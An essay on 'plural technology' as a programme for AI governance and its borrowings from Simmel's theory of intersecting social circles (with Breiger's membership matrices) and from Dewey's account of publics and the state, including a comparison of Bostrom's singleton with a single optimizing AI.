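# Simmel, Dewey and Ostrom as Sources for Plural Technology

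## What plural technology is and what it opposes

Plural technology is technology designed to support cooperation among different, overlapping social groups. Its advocates, a circle of economists, technologists and political theorists that has developed since about 2019, also call their programme "Plurality" or "digital plurality". In the dispute over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), they argue that a society should aim for many systems, each embedded in an institution such as a court, a city or a trade union, with the people and machines in each keeping a check on the rest. They oppose aiming for a single system that works out what is best for everyone and acts on it. They support this position with ideas from the German sociologist Georg Simmel, the American philosopher John Dewey and the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom.

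Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the case in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They reject the idea of a "singularity" in which one machine mind improves itself to godlike intelligence. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions that no single member understood. They expect AI to continue this sequence, and they want as much effort to go into institutions for AI agents as into the agents themselves. The usual way to train a model to behave well is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on people's judgements of its answers. Evans et al. compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", meaning roles and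 norms that hold whoever fills the roles, like those of judge, attorney and jury in a courtroom. Government and private AI systems would audit each other.

Part of their evidence comes from single models. In an earlier study, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate among several perspectives as they work through a problem, and that amplifying this debate accounts for some of their accuracy on hard tasks. That is a good reason to think argument helps reasoning, but a much weaker reason to think a society needs many systems. A debate inside one model still leaves one developer and one set of training goals, so someone who wanted a single system to run everything could welcome the result.

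This dispute involves two disagreements, one about what intelligence is and one about what people ought to build. According to *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025), researchers who regard intelligence as one general capacity expect advanced systems to form coherent goals and pursue them in every domain, so they worry about losing control. Those who regard it as a variety of capacities worry more about how specialised systems interact and about harms already under way, though plenty of researchers take both worries seriously. Knowing what intelligence is would only partly settle what to build. If a single dominant mind cannot arise, there is not much need for a movement against it, although a failed attempt to create one could do damage. The case for plural technology is more interesting if such a mind is possible.

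### The advocates and their definition

Glen Weyl, an economist, founded the RadicalxChange Foundation, the Plurality Institute and the Plural Technology Collaboratory, a research project at Microsoft. Audrey Tang, a free-software programmer and Taiwan's first digital minister, tried out the ideas behind plural technology in government and wrote *Plurality* (2024) with Weyl and a community of volunteers. Danielle Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, contributed the ideal of a "connected society", in which people readily form ties across their differences. A research workshop linked to Allen's laboratory hosted Weyl for the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality* event.

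They take their definition from Weyl (2022), whose *Why I Am a Pluralist* describes pluralism as a social philosophy that recognises and promotes "the flourishing of and cooperation between a diversity of sociocultural groups/systems". In *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024), a review of the book, Vitalik Buterin, founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, quotes this sentence as Weyl's most succinct statement of the idea.

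Weyl's pluralism makes an institutional claim and an epistemic one. The institutional claim is that groups matter in their own right, not only as vehicles for their members' interests, and that no single group, whether the nation or humanity as a whole, is central. The epistemic claim is that no single rational method can identify the best social order. For example, economics, Weyl's own profession, starts from scarce private goods and rational individuals, while sociology starts from collective goods and shared meanings. Attempts to unite fields with such different premises tend to add another field, as happened with behavioural economics, without replacing the old ones.

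The definition alone includes much that Weyl wants to exclude. Under Mussolini, the statistician Corrado Gini led the design of a body that represented Italians by industry and replaced the national parliament. This fascist institution recognised a diversity of groups. Weyl therefore adds that the set of groups must be free to change, that groups must answer to their members, and that they should look for common goals. These additions matter as much as the definition, because without them "pluralism" applies equally to Lebanon's fixed shares of power for each religion and to anything Weyl or Tang would build.

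Weyl then turns the philosophy into design principles. Institutions should give groups a formal standing and let each group decide matters that mainly concern it. The rules between groups should favour none of them, and the list of recognised groups should change as society does. The most distinctive principle is that a proposal deserves more weight when the same number of supporters come from more varied groups. Weyl's reason is partly statistical. Members of one group tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers.

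"Pluralism" is the name of the philosophy, and "Plurality" is Weyl's name for the direction in technology that would serve it. The chapter *What is ⿻?* in *Plurality* (the symbol represents overlapping groups) briefly defines it as "technology for collaboration across social difference". Most researchers mean something different by "AI pluralism". Mushkani (2026) observes in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* that the phrase usually refers to the representation of diverse values, preferences or outputs. One company's model could meet that standard by giving varied answers while the company kept control of every decision about the model. Mushkani's own objection is that the usual framing is too narrow, because an AI system also fixes what counts as an entity, a harm or a piece of evidence. This matters for plural technology too, because a system that gives standing to groups needs some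 way to decide what a group is.

### The map of three programmes

Weyl and Tang describe their programme using a set of political ideologies borrowed from a computer game. In an expansion of *Civilization VI*, players who reach the information age choose among Synthetic Technocracy, Corporate Libertarianism and Digital Democracy. The game is useful here because it ties each ideology to a technology. RadicalxChange's essay *political ideologies for the 21st century* uses the same set and begins from the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that only ideologies with a coherent vision of future technology are likely to thrive.

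*Plurality*'s chapter *A Widening Gulf* describes technocracy as the view that AI will make goods cheap and abundant. Its supporters would share out the proceeds, usually through a universal basic income, and often want strong central control over who may use the most powerful systems. Libertarianism relies on cryptography and markets to free individuals from government and other collective rule. Digital democracy, which the book renames Plurality, would use networked technology to let far more people take part in decisions, and in richer ways than an occasional vote.

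Weyl thinks each rival to Plurality is prone to its own kind of failure. In Buterin's summary, libertarianism risks a breakdown of coordination that ends in conflict, and technocracy risks centralization and authoritarian rule. Democracy in its present form, which is not one of the three programmes, risks stagnation and could lose ground to libertarianism and technocracy until it no longer competes. Weyl believes that Plurality can avoid all three failures.

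The objection to technocracy is the one that applies to AI. In the *Plurality* chapter *Living in a ⿻ World*, Weyl and Tang say technocrats hope for a "unified agent" that stands above locality and social division and gives "unbiased" answers to any economic or social problem. They object that such an agent would at best paper over the differences among groups and at worst erase them. Allen, Evans, Weyl and colleagues make a related complaint about the pursuit of artificial general intelligence in their 2021 paper *How AI Fails Us*.

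The contrast with libertarianism is easier to see in practice. Buterin compares Tang with the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who wants dissatisfied people to found new communities. In Taiwan, volunteers worked outside the official system only for a while. They built shadow versions of government websites, which visitors reached by changing the "o" in the address to a zero. Some became so popular that ministries merged the volunteers' code into the official sites.

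The map's weakest label is "technocracy". Weyl (2019), in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, defined the term as the view that most of governance and policy should be left to experts of some type, chosen on merit. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy* that nobody defends technocracy under that name; people defend evidence-based policy, and their opponents call them technocrats. Alexander has a point, and the book adds to the problem by grouping OpenAI's Sam Altman, the Chinese government's AI plan, the campaigns of the American politician Andrew Yang and the philosopher Nick Bostrom under one heading, though they agree on little. An argument that works against a central planner may not apply to someone who only wants a basic income.

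The map also omits the ways Plurality itself might fail, which Weyl had described in 2022. Technically skilled elites might write rules that look neutral but serve themselves. A system that rewards agreement among strangers requires data on who knows whom, which invites surveillance, and it gives friends a motive to hide their friendship. The rules might also be too complicated for the public to accept as legitimate. Weyl proposes decentralized protocols, offsetting incentives and experiments in cities in response, and presents these as grounds for cautious optimism, though the designs have yet to justify it.

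### Singletons and single optimizing intelligences

Bostrom's place among the technocrats needs qualifying, because the idea most often associated with him in this dispute, the singleton, is not the unified agent that Weyl and Tang attack. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom adds that it "need not be monolithic" and could contain a great variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Its inhabitants could also decide its policy.

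A single optimizing intelligence is one AI system, or one centrally run set of systems, that pursues a fixed objective on behalf of a whole society. Weyl sees this aspiration in the hope of optimizing towards human desires. This is sometimes called "coherent extrapolated volition", which means roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better.

A singleton and a single optimizing intelligence can each exist without the other. A world republic whose voters change its aims at every election is a singleton, but it has no single optimizing intelligence. A country that handed its whole economy to one AI planner would have one, but it would not be a singleton if it had armed rivals. The two coincide only in special cases, such as an unchallengeable machine with a fixed goal for the world. Bostrom suggests that even a machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions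 and go almost unnoticed in daily life.

An argument against a singleton is therefore not necessarily an argument against a unified agent, or vice versa. Bostrom argues for a singleton because some problems may be insoluble while many independent agencies share the top level of decision-making. These problems are arms races, a scramble to colonize space, and a lead in technology that lets one group dominate the rest. His argument doesn't show that an AI with a fixed objective should do the coordinating. Likewise, the objection that a unified agent erases social differences doesn't apply to a federal world republic that protects them.

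Weyl objects to the republic for a different reason, because his pluralism denies a central place to any one collective, including "global humanity". In a passage that Buterin quotes, *Plurality* favors socially aware global markets over a global government for cooperation across the widest social distances. But even a well-designed market would not obviously stop an arms race, so Bostrom's argument still needs an answer on this point.

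Both sides agree that a single point of failure is dangerous. Bostrom concedes that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it, because there are no rival states to overtake it, take in its emigrants or set a better example. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies this worry to a superintelligent tier of government. It names polycentric governance, in which many decision centres act independently under shared rules, as the strongest structural protection against correlated failure. But a hundred agencies that all rely on copies of one model may well fail on the same day, in which case their number gives no protection.

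Bostrom allows that a moral code could amount to a singleton if everyone accepted and enforced it and it were detailed enough to steer the world as a whole. Weyl wants widely accepted rules to govern dealings among all groups. If those rules became universal, binding and sufficiently detailed, a plural order would itself be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Plural technology is therefore firmly opposed to a single optimizing intelligence, but whether it also rules out a singleton depends on how much its shared rules determine.

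### What the advocates borrow, and how to test it

Advocates of plural technology take from Simmel the idea that a person's individuality comes from belonging to a combination of social groups that few or no others share. They draw on Dewey's idea that people affected by the indirect consequences of others' actions form a public, which has to build and revise its own institutions as technology changes those consequences. They also use Ostrom's finding that people can govern shared resources through many overlapping centres of decision, without handing control to one authority.

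The movement's own writings do not treat Simmel, Dewey and Ostrom as a fixed trio. Weyl's 2022 essay names Simmel and Dewey among its influences but not Ostrom, though it offers "polycentrism" as another accurate name for the position. *Plurality*'s chapter *Connected Society* discusses Simmel and Dewey alongside the land reformer Henry George and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. The book draws its definition of Plurality from Hannah Arendt, Allen and Tang. Ostrom appears more explicitly in work on AI. For example, Evans and colleagues cite her *Governing the Commons* when discussing institutional alignment.

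Three questions test whether a borrowing is faithful:

1. Does the borrower report the text correctly?
2. Does the borrower keep the conditions on which the thinker's conclusion rested?
3. Where the borrower departs from the thinker, does the borrower admit the departure and argue for it?

A writer can describe a source accurately and still misapply it. Ostrom studied people who shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems, and a writer could report her results correctly but apply them to AI agents that lack whatever made those people's institutions last. Departing from a source is not a fault if the writer acknowledges it. Weyl places his thinking closest to a progressive and pragmatist tradition that includes Simmel, Dewey and W. E. B. Du Bois, then says how he departs from it. He focuses less exclusively than many in that tradition on divisions rooted in historical injustice,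 and more on formal rules for deciding which divisions should count. Much of the essay argues for such rules, so readers can see the change and judge it.

A design can be good even if it misreads the thinker it borrows from. A voting rule based on a misreading of Simmel might produce better decisions than the rule it replaces, and a trial could show this. But the borrower can no longer use the thinker's reasons to support the design. This matters most with Ostrom, because her conclusions rest on detailed studies of working institutions. Anyone who drops her conditions needs new evidence that the design works.

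## 1890 to 1922: Simmel on individuality and intersecting social circles

Georg Simmel (1858–1918), a Berlin philosopher who helped to found sociology, first published his argument about intersecting social circles in 1890, as the fifth chapter of *Über soziale Differenzierung*, a book on how societies divide into specialised parts. He revised it for the sixth chapter of *Soziologie* (1908), titled "Die Kreuzung sozialer Kreise" ("the crossing of social circles"). He argues that individuality grew as groups that had once been nested inside one another came to overlap, so that each person belonged to a different combination of groups.

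English readers usually know the chapter as "The Web of Group-Affiliations", a title that obscures the image of intersecting circles. Reinhard Bendix chose it when he translated the 1922 edition for a volume published in 1955. Breiger (1974) reports in *The Duality of Persons and Groups* that Bendix thought a literal translation "almost meaningless" and wanted to minimise Simmel's play with geometry. But Simmel's history depends on the difference between circles that cross and circles that nest, and "web" could describe either. "Affiliation" also suggests something a person joins, whereas people are simply in several of Simmel's circles, such as the family. The American sociologist Charles Cooley used the same image in 1902, describing a man as the point where an indefinite number of circles intersect.

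Other English versions stay closer to the German. Simmel Studies' *Bibliography of Simmel's Writings in English Translation* lists a 1976 translation of the 1890 chapter as "The Intersection of Social Spheres". Nicholas Spykman's *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel* (1925) adapts the 1908 chapter and keeps Simmel's image of circles, though the wording is often Spykman's own.

### From given groups to chosen ones

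Simmel starts from an analogy with the mind, where ideas first become linked because they occur at the same time or place, and only later because their contents are alike. In Spykman's version, people likewise first associate with whoever is around them, more or less regardless of what each person is like. Later, similar people find each other across the boundaries of these mixed groups.

Living in the same village bound people together in the earliest groups, and feudalism added a bond among those who served the same lord. Spykman describes both bonds as external because they lay outside the individual's will. Only free associations let people's own motives help determine where they belonged.

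Sex and age come somewhere in between, because nobody chooses them but they can become grounds for deliberate common action. Thrower's page-by-page notes on Bendix's translation of *The Web of Group-Affiliations* record Simmel's example of a mother who sometimes sides with her son against his wife and sometimes with the wife, as another woman. Simmel also mentions clans whose members lived in different tribes. When the tribes fought, two men of the same clan avoided each other and looked for other opponents.

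Clans crossed tribes long before professional associations existed, so crossing membership can't be a modern invention. On Simmel's account, the basis on which groups form changes, as does the number of groups a person can enter. For instance, an interest in learning brought together Renaissance humanists who lived in very different circumstances. Their circle cut across older divisions, and its diversity prepared the way for further ones.

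### Medieval circles and modern ones

Medieval people often belonged to several associations too, but these circles were concentric. The Hanseatic League let a citizen take part in affairs far beyond the city walls, and guilds cooperated across a whole country. As Spykman puts it, the individual entered the larger circle as a member of an existing group and not as an individual. A merchant of Lübeck had a place in the League because Lübeck did, so someone who already knew the merchant's town would have learned nothing more about the merchant from the League membership.

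The smaller group also took in much more of its members' lives. In *Das Geld in der modernen Cultur* (Money in Modern Culture), Simmel describes a cloth-makers' guild as a social, religious and political community as well as a trade body. Spykman writes that the medieval group claimed the whole person but also supported the whole person. Modern groups ask less of their members and accept fewer obligations to them.

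A modern person might belong to a family, a profession, a social class and a couple of clubs, none of which determines the others. Two engineers can go to different churches, where each will meet people from other occupations. Thrower's notes contrast medieval groups, which brought together only equals, with modern ones, which leave individuals free to combine.

Simmel's contrast between medieval and modern groups is sharper than the historical record supports. The teaching material around Thrower's notes calls the medieval picture a sort of "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model for comparison. Real medieval towns had religious confraternities that drew members from several guilds, and many modern memberships nest, as a local union branch does inside a national federation. The distinction between nesting and crossing still holds because it describes how any two groups relate, whatever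 the century, but it is less reliable as a way of dividing one age from another.

### How memberships fix a position

Simmel compares the groups a person belongs to with coordinates. One coordinate puts a point somewhere on a line, and a second fixes its place on a plane. Each further group likewise leaves fewer people who could occupy the same social position. Spykman explains that nation, class and a subdivision of that class leave many people in the same position, whereas membership in several clubs and scientific societies, together with business connections, defines a person's position fairly well.

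A calculation makes the point clearer, though Simmel didn't offer one. Suppose that a population of 1,000,000 has five associations, each with 10% of the people as members, and that belonging to one makes belonging to the others neither more nor less likely. The expected number who belong to all five is

1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10.

A sixth association of the same kind would bring the number down to one.

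Now suppose that the five circles are nested and the smallest has 1,000 members. Those 1,000 people belong to all five circles, so they share the same position. Adding a sixth, larger circle around the others would not change this. The comparison depends on the sizes chosen, since a nested circle of ten people would be just as exact as the five crossing ones. But the number of people who share a position in nested circles depends only on the smallest circle, while each independent crossing circle reduces that number by a further factor.

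The ten people are not typical of the million, however. In the crossing example about 590,490 people belong to none of the five associations, so these groups do not distinguish them from one another. For each association, another 65,610 people belong to that one alone. Crossing circles distinguish people who join things. They can distinguish everyone only if everyone belongs to a group in each division, for instance if there are ten occupations, ten districts, ten religions and so on, all of equal size. Five such divisions would produce 100,000 combinations, with an average of ten people in each.

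Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. People who belong to one association are often more likely to belong to another, because the same income, schooling or neighbourhood leads to both. Suppose each association still has 100,000 members, but members of the first have some higher chance of belonging to the second, members of both have the same higher chance of belonging to the third, and so on through the fifth.

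| Chance of each further membership | People who belong to all five |
|---|---:|
| 10% (independent) | 10 |
| 20% | 160 |
| 50% | 6,250 |
| 90% | 65,610 |
| 100% (identical membership) | 100,000 |

At 50%, five crossing associations leave over six times as many people in the same position as the nested circles did. A lawyer who belongs to a golf club, an alumni society, an opera circle and a residents' association gains little individuality in Simmel's sense if the same few thousand people fill all four. The number of groups someone belongs to is therefore a poor guide to how distinctive their position is, unless one also knows how far the groups share members. Designers of digital identity and voting rules ran into the same problem between 2019 and 2024.

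Circles that share more members distinguish people less, so the word "intersect" can mislead. LSU's *Georg Simmel's Theory of Intersecting Social Circles*, a teaching page, compares two extremes. When the same people belong to every group, their roles reinforce each other and they may face pressure to conform. When groups share few members, a person may feel free but isolated.

### Conflict and what memberships leave out

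Simmel sees both gains and losses in belonging to intersecting circles, since people with several groups lose the certainty of having only one. Spykman writes that belonging to several circles can bring outer and inner conflict that threatens to split the personality. Marriage is an everyday example, because each spouse acquires a second family, which brings new interests and relationships but also new demands that may be impossible to satisfy together.

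Simmel nevertheless thinks that conflict can strengthen the self. A person pulled in two directions has to work out what they want and assert it, and so becomes more aware of being one person. The threat to the self and the benefit have the same origin, because only someone who is a unity can feel torn. This is plausible for a person with some room to negotiate. It is harder to accept for someone whose family and employer each threaten to cut them off, and Simmel allows that conflict may not strengthen the self in such a case. When people belong to more groups, they are also likely to have more divided loyalties.

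Conflict also occurs within groups. Merchants compete with one another but also join together to press for laws that suit their trade. Spykman writes that people want both to act with others and to act against them, and that they sometimes join an association less for its stated purpose than for its mixture of cooperation and competition. For Simmel, then, a group that removed all rivalry among its members would deny them something they joined for.

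Simmel treats the Catholic clergy as an exceptional case. It recruits from every class and so crosses all the circles in society, but the individual priest or monk gives up his earlier connections and even his name. Spykman observes that the crossing therefore exists only for the clergy as a class. An organisation can draw members from every part of society without any of them belonging to several circles.

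A person's memberships, however many, don't fully describe that person. Immanuel Kant had asked what the mind must contribute for nature to be possible. In *How is Society Possible?*, an essay in *Soziologie*, Simmel adapts the question to ask what people must assume about each other for society to be possible. One of his answers is that every member of a society is also something besides a member. Even when we deal with someone as an official, our sense that there is more to the person affects how we do it.

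Watier, Amat and Mora (2018), in *Philosophy, Cultural Philosophy and Sociology*, call this side of Simmel an "anti sociological sociology" because he denies that social causes can fully explain personality, art or even science. They quote a passage about the struggle between the individual, who wants to be a complete whole, and society, which also wants to be whole and needs the individual to be a part of it. Simmel expects this struggle to go on for ever.

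Lechner (2022), in *How Is Society Possible?*, argues that Simmel's supposed preconditions of society are not necessary and add little to our understanding of social forms. That may be right, but it would not show that a list of memberships captures a whole person, because people can be more than their social roles whether or not society depends on it.

Simmel derives individuality from groups in one chapter and places part of it beyond them in another. These claims are compatible if group memberships are coordinates that fix only a person's social position, since two colleagues with identical memberships occupy the same position but are still different people. In the chapter on circles, groups also shape a person's personality, which in turn affects which groups they join. The claim that people are nothing but the intersection of their groups therefore omits Simmel's condition that part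 of individuality lies beyond those groups.

### Secrecy and the metropolis

If people's memberships locate them so exactly, it matters who can see those memberships. *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, Kurt Wolff's collection of translations, includes Simmel's long study of secrecy. Simmel considers secrecy neither good nor bad in itself. It allows a second world to exist beside the visible one, and ordinary relationships depend on it, since friends and colleagues get along partly by not asking about everything. Modern friendships especially tend to involve only one side of a person. We share ideas with one friend and religious feeling with another, and each friendship requires some discretion about the rest of our lives.

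Crossing circles make this kind of discretion easier. In a village where the same people share family, work and parish, everyone sees most of what everyone does. In a city, the members of someone's choir may not know that the person belongs to a union. But anyone who could see all of a person's memberships would have the full set of coordinates, which in the earlier example would narrow a million people to ten. The combination of memberships that makes someone distinctive also makes them easy to identify. Simmel's two studies together imply that crossing circles protect a person only while most observers see a few of them at a time.

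Secrecy can also work against the individual. Simmel observes that secret societies tend to absorb their members and make them alike, sometimes by having them wear masks. Keeping their own secrets helps people keep several lives apart, but a group that controls what its members conceal can use that secrecy to take over their whole lives.

The tendencies Simmel describes go furthest in the large city. In *Die Großstädte und das Geistesleben*, Simmel (1903) argues that a small group has to watch its members closely to hold together, and that it can relax this control as it grows. Spykman reports a more general rule from *Soziologie*, that people keep a roughly fixed proportion between the social and the individual parts of their lives. Members of a small group have little chance to be unusual, but the group itself is distinctive. In a larger group, the members can differ more. The rule is suggestive,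 though Simmel gives no way to measure either part.

This freedom has drawbacks for city people. They encounter more strangers and stimulation than they can respond to, so they become reserved and then indifferent, and they can feel lonelier in a crowd than anywhere else. They may also cultivate odd manners to be noticed. Spykman notes that associations with a definite purpose make up for some of this isolation. They do so most fully when members have a strong sense of unity, such as the honour of a regiment or a family, but a group like that leaves less room for the freedom the city offered.

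Translation has affected this essay as well. Boy, in *The metropolis and the life of spirit by Georg Simmel*, objects that earlier translators turned *Geist* (spirit) into "mind" and *Seele* (soul) into "psyche", which makes a philosophical essay read like one in psychology. Simmel was concerned with whether a person can remain a distinct individual, but the psychological wording makes his subject seem to be an overloaded mind in need of rest.

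### Two kinds of individualism

In *Grundfragen der Soziologie*, Simmel (1917) distinguishes two ideas of individuality, which he calls quantitative and qualitative individualism. The quantitative idea belongs to the eighteenth century and to Kant. It holds that people share the same humanity beneath their ties to guild, estate and church, so they should be free and equal. The qualitative idea came with the Romantics, and holds that each person is unique and should become what only they can be.

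Simmel distinguishes *Einzelheit*, being a single one, from *Einzigkeit*, being the only one. He links the first with free competition and the second with the division of labour. Watier and colleagues add that he sometimes presents this as a contrast between "Latin" and "Germanic" individuality, and they treat these as idealised figures.

Simmel's intersecting circles mainly support qualitative individualism, because they explain how people come to occupy different social positions. They don't explain why people in different positions should count equally. One person, one vote follows fairly directly from quantitative individualism, which the circles cannot replace. Counting rare combinations of memberships doesn't fully establish qualitative individualism either, because it can show that only ten people share a position but not that any of them has developed a distinct individuality from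 it.

### A tendency or a recommendation?

Simmel mostly writes as an observer of change. He ends his essay on the metropolis by saying that our task is neither to accuse nor to pardon but to understand. In his argument about circles, he does not say how many associations a legislator should recognise or what powers to give them.

Simmel's description carries a value judgment, because he treats the number of circles a person moves in as one measure of culture. *Intersectional Individuality* (2016) argues that he interprets increasingly complex intersections as a sign of advancing civilisation, and that he celebrated the modern society that produced them. The same article compares him with feminist writers on "intersectionality", who use the image to criticise inequality in that society. The comparison shows that counting circles can miss inequality. Two people can stand at equally rare intersections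 even though one has access to several professions and the other is shut out of all of them.

Simmel's politics make it even harder to present him as a democratic reformer. *Georg Simmel's political thought* (Moebius, 2021) attributes to him a "liberal-Nietzschean aristocratic individualism" and rejects the common view that he was apolitical before 1914. This outlook values distinction among people more than an equal share in decisions. *The Significance of Simmel's Work* (Coser, 1977) calls his view of modern culture ambivalent.

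Simmel is best read as describing a historical tendency, approving of much of it and worrying about the rest. Those who, like Weyl, want institutions to promote crossing memberships can cite him on how such memberships affect people, but they have to argue for promoting them on other grounds.

### Breiger's matrices

In 1974 the American sociologist Ronald Breiger turned Simmel's image into a method for analysing data. Two people are linked when they belong to the same group, and two groups are linked when they share a member. Breiger records both kinds of link in one table, *A*, with a row for each person and a column for each group. An entry is 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 if not. Here is a small example.

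| *A* | Choir | Union | Parish |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clara | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number of groups two people share is the number of columns where both of their rows have a 1. Anna and Ben share two groups, Ben and Clara share one, and Anna and Clara share none. The matrix *P* = *AA*ᵀ gives this number for every pair, where the transpose *A*ᵀ is *A* with its rows and columns exchanged.

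| *P* = *AA*ᵀ | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Anna | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Clara | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each number on the diagonal comes from comparing a person with themselves, so it is the number of groups that person belongs to. Multiplying in the other order compares columns, so *G* = *A*ᵀ*A* counts the members each pair of groups has in common.

| *G* = *A*ᵀ*A* | Choir | Union | Parish |
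|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Choir | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Union | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Parish | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This diagonal counts each group's members. Both diagonals add up to six, the number of memberships in the original table. Ben, a person in *P*, is the only link between the choir and the parish in *G*, while the parish, a group in *G*, is the only link between Ben and Clara in *P*. Breiger calls this relation "duality". Choir and union membership are perfectly correlated in this example because the two groups have the same members, so knowing who is in the union does not help distinguish Anna from Ben.

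Breiger tested the method on a record of 18 women in a Southern town and the 14 social events they attended, which Allison Davis and colleagues had published in 1941. Of the 153 pairs of women, 139 had attended at least one event together, so *P* showed hardly any divisions. Breiger then used *G* to identify and remove four events that shared guests with every other event. The proportion of connected pairs fell from 91% to 30%, and two cliques emerged. The sociologist George Homans had described cliques of seven and five women, and Breiger's were the same except that each also included one woman whom Homans had considered marginal. The events that drew guests from across the group had concealed these divisions, much as knowing someone's nation reveals little about their place within it.

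Faust (1997) points out that the table *A* determines both products, *P* and *G*, but that neither product alone determines *A*. Suppose that three people each belong to two groups and that every pair has one group in common. They might have three groups of two. Or all three might belong to one group, with each also belonging to a second group that neither of the others has joined. *P* is the same in both cases, although all three meet together only in the second.

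Breiger also lets some memberships matter more than others, following Simmel's remark that a person often starts from one main group and moves outward to others. A second table, *F*, records only each person's primary group, and *FA*ᵀ gives ties that can run in one direction. If Clara's primary group is the parish and Ben's is the choir, Ben counts as an influence on Clara because he also belongs to the parish, but she doesn't count as an influence on him because she isn't in the choir. This recovers some of the difference between a central loyalty and a casual one, but the researcher has to decide beforehand which group is primary. The method also covers only groups whose membership lists a researcher can obtain or reconstruct, so it omits any that people have kept secret.

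## 1927 to 1998: Dewey on publics, the state and experiment

Simmel explained how people come to belong to many groups at once, but he gave no rule for when a government should interfere with those groups. John Dewey (1859–1952) proposed one in lectures at Kenyon College, Ohio, in January 1926, which he expanded into a book the following year. As a pragmatist, Dewey judged ideas by the difference they make in practice, and he judged political institutions the same way.

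### How consequences create a public

Dewey (1927), in *The public and its problems*, starts his account of the state from things anyone can observe. What people do affects others, people notice some of these effects, and they then try to secure the ones they like and prevent the rest. Many other theories of the state begin with a cause, such as a social instinct, a contract or the will of God. Dewey objects that causes like these explain nothing. Saying that people form states because they are political animals is like saying that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

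A conversation between A and B is private if only they gain or lose by it. It takes on a public character if it affects the welfare of many other people, whether the speakers are a king and his prime minister or merchants planning to monopolise a market. The distinction depends on who bears the results, not on the speakers' rank or intentions. A public consists of everyone so seriously affected by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings that those consequences need systematic attention.

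Dewey doesn't use "private" to mean selfish or "public" to mean good. Scientists working for their own pleasure have benefited whole communities, and governments have fought wars that did only harm.

Dewey's historical example is the blood feud. An injury was once a matter between the person who caused it and the person who suffered it. But each side called on friends and relatives, and the quarrel could last for generations. When people recognised the damage to whole families, those involved had a common interest in containing the feud, and they set up compensation and other ways of making peace.

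Almost every act affects somebody else a little, so Dewey needs a way to tell which consequences matter. He considers whether they reach far in space or time, whether they are settled and recurrent, and whether anyone can repair them. A dental appointment mainly concerns the dentist and the patient, but the practice of dentistry affects so many people that the state examines and licenses dentists. Anyone may make a track through a forest, but a road everybody depends on is usually a public concern. Children who miss schooling can rarely make it up later, so even taxpayers without children pay for schools.

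These are all questions of degree, and Dewey admits that "importance" remains vague. He thinks people have to find the line between private and public by experiment. The line also moves when beliefs about consequences change. While people thought the gods would punish a whole city for one person's impiety, worship was public business. It became private once they thought it affected only the believer's own fate. Dewey accepts the uncomfortable implication that, given the older belief, persecution was as justifiable as punishing any crime. A false belief about consequences can therefore create a public that does great harm, and the theory's main protection against this is better inquiry into the actual consequences.

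### Officials and the state

The people in a public may never have met, and may not know that they share an interest. Dewey calls a public in this condition inchoate. A public becomes a state when it has officials, such as judges, legislators and inspectors, who look after the interests its members share. The state therefore includes the public and its government. Voters count as officials too, because a vote is supposed to express a judgment about the public interest. All officials keep their private interests, and Dewey thinks the most serious problem of government comes from this double role.

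Dewey rates a state by how well its public has organised itself and how well its officials serve that public. He thinks that no constitution is best for every time and place and that each generation has to discover its state again, because new technology changes what people do to one another and so changes who is affected. The existing institutions serve an older public, whose officials still hold power. "To form itself, the public has to break existing political forms," he writes, and he thinks this is why states so often change only by revolution.

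Weyl's principle that the list of recognised groups should change as society does fits this argument well. But a public in Dewey's sense need not be a group with members. The people who live downstream of a factory may belong to different churches, unions and parties and share only the water. Membership lists like those Breiger analysed would not identify them as a public. A voting system that gives weight to known groups could therefore miss the people Dewey was most concerned about, those who have not yet found one another.

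### Groups without a protected sphere

At the end of his second chapter, Dewey compares his theory with the pluralist view that the state is one association among many and that its job is to settle conflicts among the others. Dewey agrees that society consists of many overlapping associations, and says that no single thing called "society" exists apart from them. But he regards this plurality as a plain fact, which includes groups that are "good, bad and indifferent". He writes that his own theory "is not a doctrine which prescribes inherent limits to state action."

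His reason follows from the definition of a public. What a group does can affect outsiders who have no say in it, and these effects can change. The state therefore cannot treat each group as having a fixed sphere and only stop one from trespassing on another. Sometimes the only way to protect the outsiders is to change how the group works internally, so the state may set conditions that require, in Dewey's words, "a large measure of reconstruction within that group".

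Dewey gives no detailed case at this point, but one example would be a union that controls entry to a trade and admits only its members' sons. Such a union harms everyone it turns away, and a treaty between the union and other groups would help them only if it changed the union's admission rules. The same reasoning applies to a company that poisons a river, or to a church that runs the only school in a district.

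Dewey calls the state a "distinctive and secondary form of association" and doesn't regard it as sacred. He thinks it should usually stay out of friendship, science and worship. His theory could support extensive regulation in one decade and very little in the next.

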